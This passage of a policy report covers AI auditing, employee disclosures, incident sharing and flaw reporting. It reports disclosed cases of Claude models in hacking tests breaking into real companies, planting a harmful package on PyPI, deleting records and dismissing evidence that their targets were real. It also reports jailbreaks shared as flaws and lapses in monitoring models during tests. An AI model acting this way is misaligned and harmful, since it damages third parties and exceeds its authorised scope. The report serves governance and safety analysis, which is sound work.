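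STREAM and audit cards both use a fixed format, which makes omissions much easier to notice and lets readers compare one developer's report with another's. Neither format improves the tests themselves, though, and a company can still fill in every field with something vague. STREAM's questions seem more urgent for frontier developers because they apply to the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Audit cards are more useful when an outsider did the work.

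A business customer needs more than either of these would give the public. According to Desai, whose firm sells assessments, executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who did the assessment, whether the assessors had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Customers also need details that apply only to them. An airline buying the refund agent described earlier would want to know whether the testers attacked the version it is about to install, with the same payment tools and refund limit. A public summary reporting "no critical findings" might be based on a test in which the agent could refund at most $50, and that would be weak evidence of safety for an airline that lets the agent refund $2,000.

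The airline should also ask which problems remain open, when the supplier expects to fix them, how the supplier will tell it about changes to the agent, and which precautions the supplier assumes the airline will take. The last question is easy to forget, but if the tests assumed that a person approves every refund above $500 and the airline has nobody doing this, the favorable result doesn't apply to the airline.

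None of this has to be public. Suppliers could share these details with customers under confidentiality agreements, as they already do with SOC 2 reports. Small customers may lack the staff to read a long technical report, so suppliers should put the scope and the open problems on the first page.

### When employees disclose

Employees often know what a company's reports leave out, but three dismissals at OpenAI have made it less clear what employees may disclose. On 1 October 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had left, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

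According to press reports, the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. Nolan cites a report that at least some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research.

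The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what they said about the reasons for their firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The researchers say that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked to have it removed, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

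Balesni's case bears more directly on what developers may tell each other. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed his cross-company work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, including clear violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

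Both accounts could be largely true. An employee may have permission to talk to an auditor and still share something he wasn't allowed to, especially if the company is still working out its rules. The reported use of disappearing messages doesn't settle much, because people use that setting out of habit as well as to hide things. It may also have erased messages that would have cleared the researchers. Someone outside OpenAI's management could examine whatever evidence remains and publish a conclusion without repeating the confidential information.

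#### What whistleblower protection covers

Even if the researchers had shared evidence of danger, the law might not have protected them. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who says the law protects California whistleblowers from dismissal only when they report to the government or law enforcement, or inside their own company. It doesn't cover disclosures to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected, though he says this doesn't make the dismissals right.

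If an engineer discovers that somebody switched off a monitor during a training run, the law could, on Bullock's reading, protect them for telling a manager or the state's attorney general, but not for telling a newspaper or METR. An evaluator embedded in the company is still a private third party. The evaluator may therefore be one of the riskiest people to tell if the company hasn't authorised the conversation, despite being the person best able to understand the engineer's warning.

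Reporting a concern inside the company may be safe for employees and still achieve nothing. Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar did not mention the warnings. If this is accurate, the employees used the channel the law protects, and neither the public nor Congress heard about the warnings until journalists did.

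Contracts can discourage people from speaking up as effectively as dismissals, because employees who think they have signed away their right to approach a regulator are unlikely to use it. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI had illegally issued restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

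The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. An unlimited promise would be hard to defend, because an employee could send a training method to a competitor and call it safety information. The company could avoid most of that problem with a narrower promise not to punish employees for anything they tell an approved evaluator in good faith about a subject the evaluator is assessing. The evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement, so the company's secrets should go no further. The company could still discipline anyone who sent the same material elsewhere.

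## How are incidents, flaws and warnings shared between organisations?

Developers build their models in similar ways, so a dangerous flaw in one company's model often exists in its competitors' models too. A company that finds such a flaw can warn the other developers, a government, or both. An outsider who finds one has to work out which developer to tell and whether doing so is legally safe.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating information sharing and incident reporting as one activity. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, so that everyone learns from it. Incident reporting starts after a defined event and usually runs one way, from a company to an authority. The Forum wants them kept separate because companies will tell each other less if a candid remark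 could trigger a legal duty to report. That worry is fair, but the Forum also wants to leave near-misses mostly to voluntary channels, which would let companies keep many embarrassing ones among themselves.

### What frontier developers tell each other

In March 2025, all the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

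- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as a group that is trying to break into developers' systems or manipulate their models
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human direction

The company that receives the information may use it for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. If Google tells OpenAI about a new jailbreak, for example, OpenAI may use the information to improve its filters, test its models, plan its response to an attack or create training examples that teach its models to resist the jailbreak, but not to win Google's customers.

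This rule is easiest to apply to information about jailbreaks, which has few honest uses other than fixing them. It is much harder to apply to information about capabilities, because researchers can't forget that a rival's model has become far better at, say, finding software flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that could have good or bad purposes. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It hasn't said how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they acted on them, or whether some members shared much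 more than others. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

The Forum's sharing is also limited by its membership. Its member list in May didn't include SpaceX or Nvidia, which both joined the White House accord, or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

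#### Sharing centres and traffic-light markings

Cybersecurity has had similar arrangements for much longer. Since the late 1990s, American industries such as banking and electric power have set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). If a bank notices a new kind of attack, it tells its industry's centre, whose analysts can remove the bank's name, compare the report with others and warn the other members.

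Organisations that share such warnings commonly mark them with the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass a message on. The current version, which an international association of security teams called FIRST published in 2022, has these markings:

| Marking | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
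| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

These markings control who sees a warning, while the Forum's published rules mainly control what a recipient may do with it. A developer needs both. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a jailbreak that also works on a model hosted by a cloud company, OpenAI's engineers need to know whether they may tell the cloud company. They could learn this from a one-word marking such as "amber". The Forum describes its exchanges as secure and confidential, but its public documents don't mention such markings.

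The protocol relies on trust, because a marking isn't a contract and the sender may never find out who ignored it. Still, it lets a sender restrict one detail without holding back the whole warning. For example, the sender could mark the jailbreak itself red and the advice on blocking it green.

An ISAC in a sector with thousands of banks also receives enough reports to hide the source of any one of them. The Forum will find this hard to copy. It has six members, most of whom know what the others are working on, so removing the company's name from a report may not hide much.

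#### The joint tests of 2025

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published the results in August.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more false answers. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in many tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

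A competitor is in some ways a good tester, because it has skilled staff, its own unpublished tests and no wish to flatter. But each company was better at getting good results from its own models than from the other's, so the tests didn't compare the models fairly. Each also knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which might have made both soften their criticism. Neither could see the other's training records or internal models, so the exercise was closer to black-box testing than to an audit.

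Such cooperation is also fragile because the companies are rivals. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said OpenAI could still run safety tests.

### Why companies share too little

Suppose each of six developers finds one new flaw a month. Sharing a flaw costs the finder $200,000 in staff time and legal review, and saves each of the other five $100,000. If all six share, each saves $500,000 a month from the others' reports and spends $200,000 on its own, for a net gain of $300,000. But a company that receives the others' reports without sharing its own gains the full $500,000, so each has a reason to keep quiet, even though none of them gains anything if they all do.

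Economists call it free riding when a company uses the information others share but doesn't share its own. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) concluded in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* that sharing can lower companies' security costs, but that they will share too little unless something rewards them for it. Members of an information-sharing group could expel a company that only listens, but they can't see which flaws it has found and kept to itself.

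Competition gives companies one reason not to share warnings, because a warning helps a rival. But in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) found that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries. In their model, one company's sharing also encourages others to share and to invest in security. This is encouraging for frontier AI, but the result is theoretical and depends on customers caring about security and being able to notice it.

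Legal risk can outweigh all of these benefits. If each shared flaw carried a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $50 million, that would add $500,000 to the expected cost of sharing it, bringing the total to $700,000. Sharing would then cost the company more than it saved all the other companies combined, so even a company that cared only about the industry as a whole would stay silent.

Concern for reputation can also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their stock-market value within two days of announcing a security breach. The drop may partly reflect the damage from the breach itself, but managers who can't undo a breach may still be able to avoid announcing it.

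Competition law discourages companies from discussing some subjects, because an agreement between rivals to delay a product can look like a cartel. Warnings about attacks carry much less legal risk. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. A warning about a jailbreak fits that description fairly well, but a discussion of which capabilities to hold back from sale may not.

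#### What confidentiality and legal protection change

The best evidence that protecting people who report problems matters comes from aviation. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment when they reported their own mistakes, and in one year they filed about 15 reports. In 2001 a law made reports confidential, protected controllers who reported from punishment except in serious cases, and made it an offence not to report. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, records that controllers filed 980 reports the following year.

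Most of the events behind the 65-fold rise in Danish aviation reports had presumably been happening all along without the authorities hearing about them. The law introduced both a duty to report and protection for those who reported, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. But the duty alone would probably have produced fewer reports, because a controller who expected to lose their licence could easily have decided that nothing worth reporting had happened.

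Who receives the reports also matters. In 1975, the US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme with limited immunity, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them. The following year NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and began removing names from them.

Confidentiality reduces the risk to an AI developer's reputation, and legal protection reduces the risk of a lawsuit. In the six-company example, removing the $500,000 legal risk would make sharing worthwhile for the group again. It wouldn't stop free riding, because a company could still gain more by receiving information without sharing any. A sharing scheme therefore needs to reward companies that contribute, for example by giving them earlier or more detailed warnings.

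American companies have relied on a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits, and from competition law, when they share information about cyber threats. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that the law's liability protections would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted. The law covers methods of defeating a security control, which may include jailbreaks, but it probably doesn't cover a warning that a model has become good at designing biological viruses.

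### What reaches governments

#### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave the US Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies and voluntary industry partners. AI models had become very good at finding flaws in software, and the government feared that attackers would exploit those flaws before anyone fixed them.

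Under the order, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent, and help distribute the repairs. Coordination is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software without knowing about each other. Checking matters because AI tools can produce far more reports than a program's maintainers can read, and some of those reports will be wrong.

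The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, officials said it was already receiving reports and prioritising repairs. They said it would also use closed models from frontier developers, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for more flaws.

Much less is known about how Gold Eagle works from day to day. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the government hadn't said which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive reports, or how Gold Eagle would fit with the existing programmes of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make them. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*,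 it wasn't open to the public in August, and it was unclear who would be able to use it.

Sources also seem to disagree about the name and launch date of its reporting platform. CyberScoop calls it VINTS and describes it as already in use in July. It appears to be the same system as VINCE-NT, which was due to open on 17 September, according to *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* by CERT/CC, a long-established team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate repairs. From 17 November, anyone reporting a flaw to CISA would have to use the new platform.

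*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Faegre Drinker reports doubts about the Treasury's authority to coordinate other agencies and about whether CERT/CC could handle the volume of reports that AI would produce. A single platform holding thousands of unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for spies. Its operators could reduce this risk by deleting the details of each flaw once a fix is released and storing the most serious ones elsewhere.

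As the order describes it, Gold Eagle collects information about flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. It isn't for reporting flaws in AI models or accidents involving AI agents. If an agent escaped from a test by exploiting a flaw in a widely used program, Gold Eagle could help get the program repaired, but the order doesn't direct it to investigate why the agent carried out the attack.

#### Reports of AI incidents

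Some laws require developers to report serious AI incidents, with deadlines that vary by jurisdiction. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that these laws don't work reliably. The public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that AI agents had broken into and the developers' own announcements.

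Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold at which the state's law requires a report. That threshold is probably too high, because an attack by AI agents on another company's systems seems like the kind of event a government would want to hear about. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

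The Forum wants precise definitions of what must be reported, tied to concrete harms. It reasonably argues that if the law required a report every time a model did something odd, officials would receive more reports than they could handle, and each company would interpret the rule differently. But a precise definition can still have a low threshold. "An AI system gained access to a computer that its operator had no permission to use" is precise, and it would have covered the Hugging Face attack before anyone knew how much harm it had done.

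#### The US–China channel

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Little is publicly known about how the channel works, who answers it, what counts as an incident or whether either country has used it.

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly contained test, the Chinese government might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick message from the American government could explain what had happened and help the power company stop the agent. China would have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that really had attacked the power company could send the same one. The message would be much more useful if it included evidence that China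 could check, such as the agent's instructions or the addresses of the computers it was using.

Older channels between the United States and China have sometimes failed when they were needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A channel that technical staff use every month for minor incidents might be more reliable in a crisis than one that ministers keep for emergencies.

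### How outsiders report flaws

Flaw disclosure means reporting a fault in an AI system to the people who can fix it or are affected by it. Anyone might find one, including a customer, an academic or a teenager using the system for homework.

A passenger might discover that an airline's AI refund agent reveals other people's bookings when asked in a certain way. The fault could lie in the airline's settings, the software company's agent or the frontier developer's model. The passenger wouldn't know which, and each company could truthfully say that the others should investigate. If the fault is in the model, hundreds of other companies' agents may share it.

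Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) proposed remedies for this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which brought together specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They wanted AI companies to adopt practices that software companies had developed over decades, adapted for AI. Software security programmes mostly deal with break-ins, but an AI model can also cause harm by giving biased, false or dangerous answers to people who haven't attacked it.

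#### A standard report

Longpre and colleagues designed a form for reporting flaws. The person who found the flaw records which system and version they used, when the flaw appeared, what happened, how to reproduce it, which policy or expectation the behavior violated, who might be harmed, and how serious and common the problem seems.

Reporting how often a flaw occurs matters more for AI than for most software, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A report of "3 bad answers in 40 attempts" gives the developer a rate to test against after a fix, which a screenshot of the worst answer does not.

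A standard form also lets the people who receive reports sort them automatically, recognise duplicates and send the same report to several companies without rewriting it. But the passenger in the example won't know the model's version and may not know that a model is involved. The form should therefore accept incomplete reports, and the airline should fill in the rest.

#### Safe harbour

A researcher who looks for flaws may break a company's terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get past safeguards. The company could close the researcher's account or, in theory, sue. Longpre and colleagues ask developers for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows published rules. The rules would include not harming real users, not keeping private data, and giving the company time to fix a flaw before the researcher publishes it.

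Even if a company promises not to sue researchers, its automatic systems can still ban them for sending suspicious prompts. In an earlier proposal, Longpre and others therefore distinguished a legal safe harbour from a technical one, which protects researchers' accounts. Most people who test models are more likely to lose access than to face a trial.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, and a company can't be sure of anyone's intentions, so its promise to protect researchers has to depend on their conduct. Someone who sends 200 dangerous prompts, reports the results within a week and shares them with nobody else has behaved like a researcher, while someone who reports a flaw only after the company has caught them using it has not. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, it seems reasonable to ask researchers to register before they start.

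A company's promise not to take legal action can't stop a third party from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. This helps people who look for security flaws, but it is less clear that it helps someone testing a hiring model for discrimination, which isn't security research in the usual sense.

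#### One flaw, many models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that also broke the safeguards of commercial models from several companies. Someone who finds such a flaw has to contact each company separately, and may forget or not know about some of them. A proposed coordination centre for AI flaws would receive one report and pass it to every developer, host and product maker that needed it.

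CERT/CC, which has long coordinated reports of software flaws, used to pass messages between the finder of a flaw and each company. It says it moved to a single shared space, where everyone involved can talk directly, because this is faster and builds trust. A company has to open an account before it can see the reports, so a similar centre for AI would need to sign up developers before an emergency.

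Telling more organisations about a flaw makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it before a repair is ready, the chance of a leak is about 6% with six organisations and about 87% with 200. The centre should therefore first tell the developers who can repair the flaw at its source, and tell product makers later, except those who can protect their customers in the meantime.

This works badly for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't repair or monitor copies on other people's computers. A law that relies on developers' reports will therefore miss most accidents involving these models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting partly for this reason. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm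 that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents were in circulation, and about half of the downloaded ones could work in unrestricted environments.

An independent body could collect reports from victims, who are often the first to notice an incident. But victims may not know that an AI agent was responsible, and they sometimes notice nothing, as in the following case.

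### Anthropic's four incidents

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during four sets of hacking tests. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems | Nobody, as far as is known |
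| From April | Three other Claude models did the same in separate tests | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack | The public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic began searching its records, stopped its hacking tests and found three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic sent out notifications | Irregular, and two of the three affected organisations; Anthropic was still trying to reach the last one on 30 July |
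| 30 July | Anthropic published its first report | The public |
| August | Anthropic found the January incident while gathering records for METR | Anthropic, and later the affected parties |
| 31 August | Anthropic described its changes to testing and security | The public |
| 9 September | Anthropic published a longer report, including the January incident | The public |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. In the one with the most serious effects, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target and reached a database of customer or business records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful program in PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic also told the people who run PyPI. In the third, an internal research model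 broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic had the evidence in its records for about three months in the earliest of these cases and about seven in the January one. It acted quickly once it looked, telling the victims three days after finding the incidents and the public three days after that. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore have made little difference, but a duty to search the records of dangerous tests soon after each one would have made much more.

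Anthropic searched for similar incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the same sequence of events. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and may also have talked privately, but Anthropic credits the public warning. This is good evidence that open disclosure can prompt other companies to look for the same problem, including companies outside any private agreement.

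#### What changed between the reports

The first search covered 141,006 test runs, but relied on AI agents to find the relevant records and missed some. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have taken longer to discover the fourth if it hadn't been preparing to show its records to METR for an outside review.

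The September report also made the Opus 4.7 incident look more serious. In July, Anthropic had said that the model extracted passwords and similar credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In September, it said that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and too willing to do harm to finish a task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said.

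A first report should cover what happened and who was affected, and leave the causes for later. The Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, and the July explanation was unreliable. But waiting until the investigation was complete would have delayed the warning to victims, who needed to know at once that someone had their passwords, and to other developers, who needed to check their own tests. Anthropic could have left out its theory in July without making the warning any less useful.

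On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two details in the new report. The harmful program had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had gained access to only one neighboring system, not several. Both corrections made the incidents look slightly less serious, but marking them openly helps readers trust the rest of the report.

#### What Anthropic shared, and what it kept back

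In July, Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations, but it has since published the one from the Mythos 5 incident. Outside researchers can now check Anthropic's conclusions against that transcript, at least for the behaviour that worried the company most. Anthropic did not name the victims, which seems right because they had done nothing wrong and an attacker might have tried the same weaknesses again.

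Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. This matters because Anthropic had chosen what to search for and how to describe what it found.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains lessons that other organisations can use directly. Anthropic asks every outside group that tests its unreleased models with weakened hacking safeguards to check that the test environment is sealed, tell the model exactly which systems it may attack, make sure the task is possible and watch the test as it happens. Many of these groups also test other developers' models, so they could apply the new rules there too, without any agreement between the developers.

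The July report doesn't mention any notice to a regulator, though Anthropic may have given one. Anthropic did encourage other developers to review their own tests. According to Matias and Zhang, the search for similar incidents after the OpenAI disclosure soon turned up previously undiscovered or undisclosed cases at other firms.

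## Who should choose, pay and check the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that reports bad news. Even without threats, auditors can see which reports get them rehired. Friendships with staff can also bias evaluators who work inside the company, but moving them outside wouldn't remove the financial incentive.

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from an AI developer and expects another five years of work. If an honest but harsh report has a 40% chance of ending the contract, it costs the auditor $2 million on average. A lenient report might cost the auditor $10 million in other business if discovered, but with a 5% chance of discovery, the average cost is just $500,000. If someone reliably rechecked one audit in five, that average would rise to at least $2 million. If the developer couldn't replace its auditor, the auditor would lose no money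 by writing the harsh report.

Evaluators that take no fees have a milder version of the same problem. METR doesn't charge the companies it assesses, but any of them can refuse to let it test their next model.

### Enron and the board that followed

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States when it audited Enron, an energy company that used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts off its books. According to Fox News (2015), Andersen's staff discussed the finance chief's conflicts of interest at a meeting in February 2001 but decided to keep Enron as a client. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they thought they could manage the risks.

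Enron collapsed that December. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen over its handling of the audit, and the firm gave up its US accounting licences. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the damage to the firm's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business. The case shows that a valuable reputation isn't always enough to make an auditor give up a lucrative client. It doesn't prove that the fees corrupted Andersen's partners, who may have honestly believed that the risks were manageable.

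Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms, publishes the results and can punish the firms. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them instead of the managers. The board is funded by a levy on public companies, brokers and dealers. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* puts the 2026 levy at $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million.

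An oversight board can weaken too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that in the board's 2022 and 2023 inspections of the four largest audit firms, 26% of the audits inspected had serious deficiencies, meaning that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget.

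The last drop is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. The firms may have improved their audits a lot, but the board hasn't explained how, though it published a study of the smaller improvement a year earlier. Firms can also contest draft findings in private before publication. The blog post suggests, as speculation, that the board or the SEC removed some findings. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the drafts confidential. If governments create a similar board for AI auditors, it should at least publish how many draft findings it dropped after the firms objected.

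### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions.

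The existing rules were fairly strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), so many auditors couldn't have been taking all the required measurements.

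The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. The others had a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
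4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their results matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just under it. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

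Under the new system, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The average fall was 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how much readings typically vary. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives and not just better auditors.

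The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because without rechecks auditors could keep the higher pay without doing more careful work, and rechecks would do less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

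### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But AI auditors face the same basic conflict of interest, and the finding that the same audit firms behaved differently under different rules is hard to dismiss. Gujarat's old safeguards, including certification and limits on how long an auditor could serve one client, resemble much of what people now propose for AI. They weren't enough while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

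The lesson about price also seems to apply to AI audits. A developer that pays for three days of testing won't get three months' worth, even from an honest evaluator. Whoever sets the fee should base it on the work needed to check the claim.

AI audits would be harder to recheck than pollution audits. Pollution auditors measure a chemical with standard equipment and compare the result with a legal limit, so a second reading soon afterwards is a good test of the first. AI audits often depend on judgment. If two teams studied how much of Anthropic's faster progress was due to AI, one might say 80% and the other 50% without either being careless or dishonest. Paying them to agree would encourage each team to guess what the other would say.

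Rechecks could still work for narrower claims. A second team could rerun a sample of tests, count the people with access to a model's weights, or confirm that customers get the model the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a separate auditor repeat a whole audit with the same access. This would show how often auditors disagree, which is useful even when nobody can tell which auditor is right. But each recheck would give another group access to the developer's secrets.

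The experiment also relied on a regulator with power over the plants. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once for breaking the rules, so managers had reason to care what an honest auditor would report. AI developers have less reason to care. The Belfer Center found few documented responses to serious findings about AI models, and only one case of binding government action. Better incentives for AI auditors would probably make their reports more accurate, but wouldn't necessarily make the models safer.

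Even in Gujarat, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in each year of the experiment. Some were probably exempt, and others chose to risk a penalty.

### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the requirement under Local Law 144. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers can't use certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had a bias audit and the employers have given the required notices. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses the auditor.

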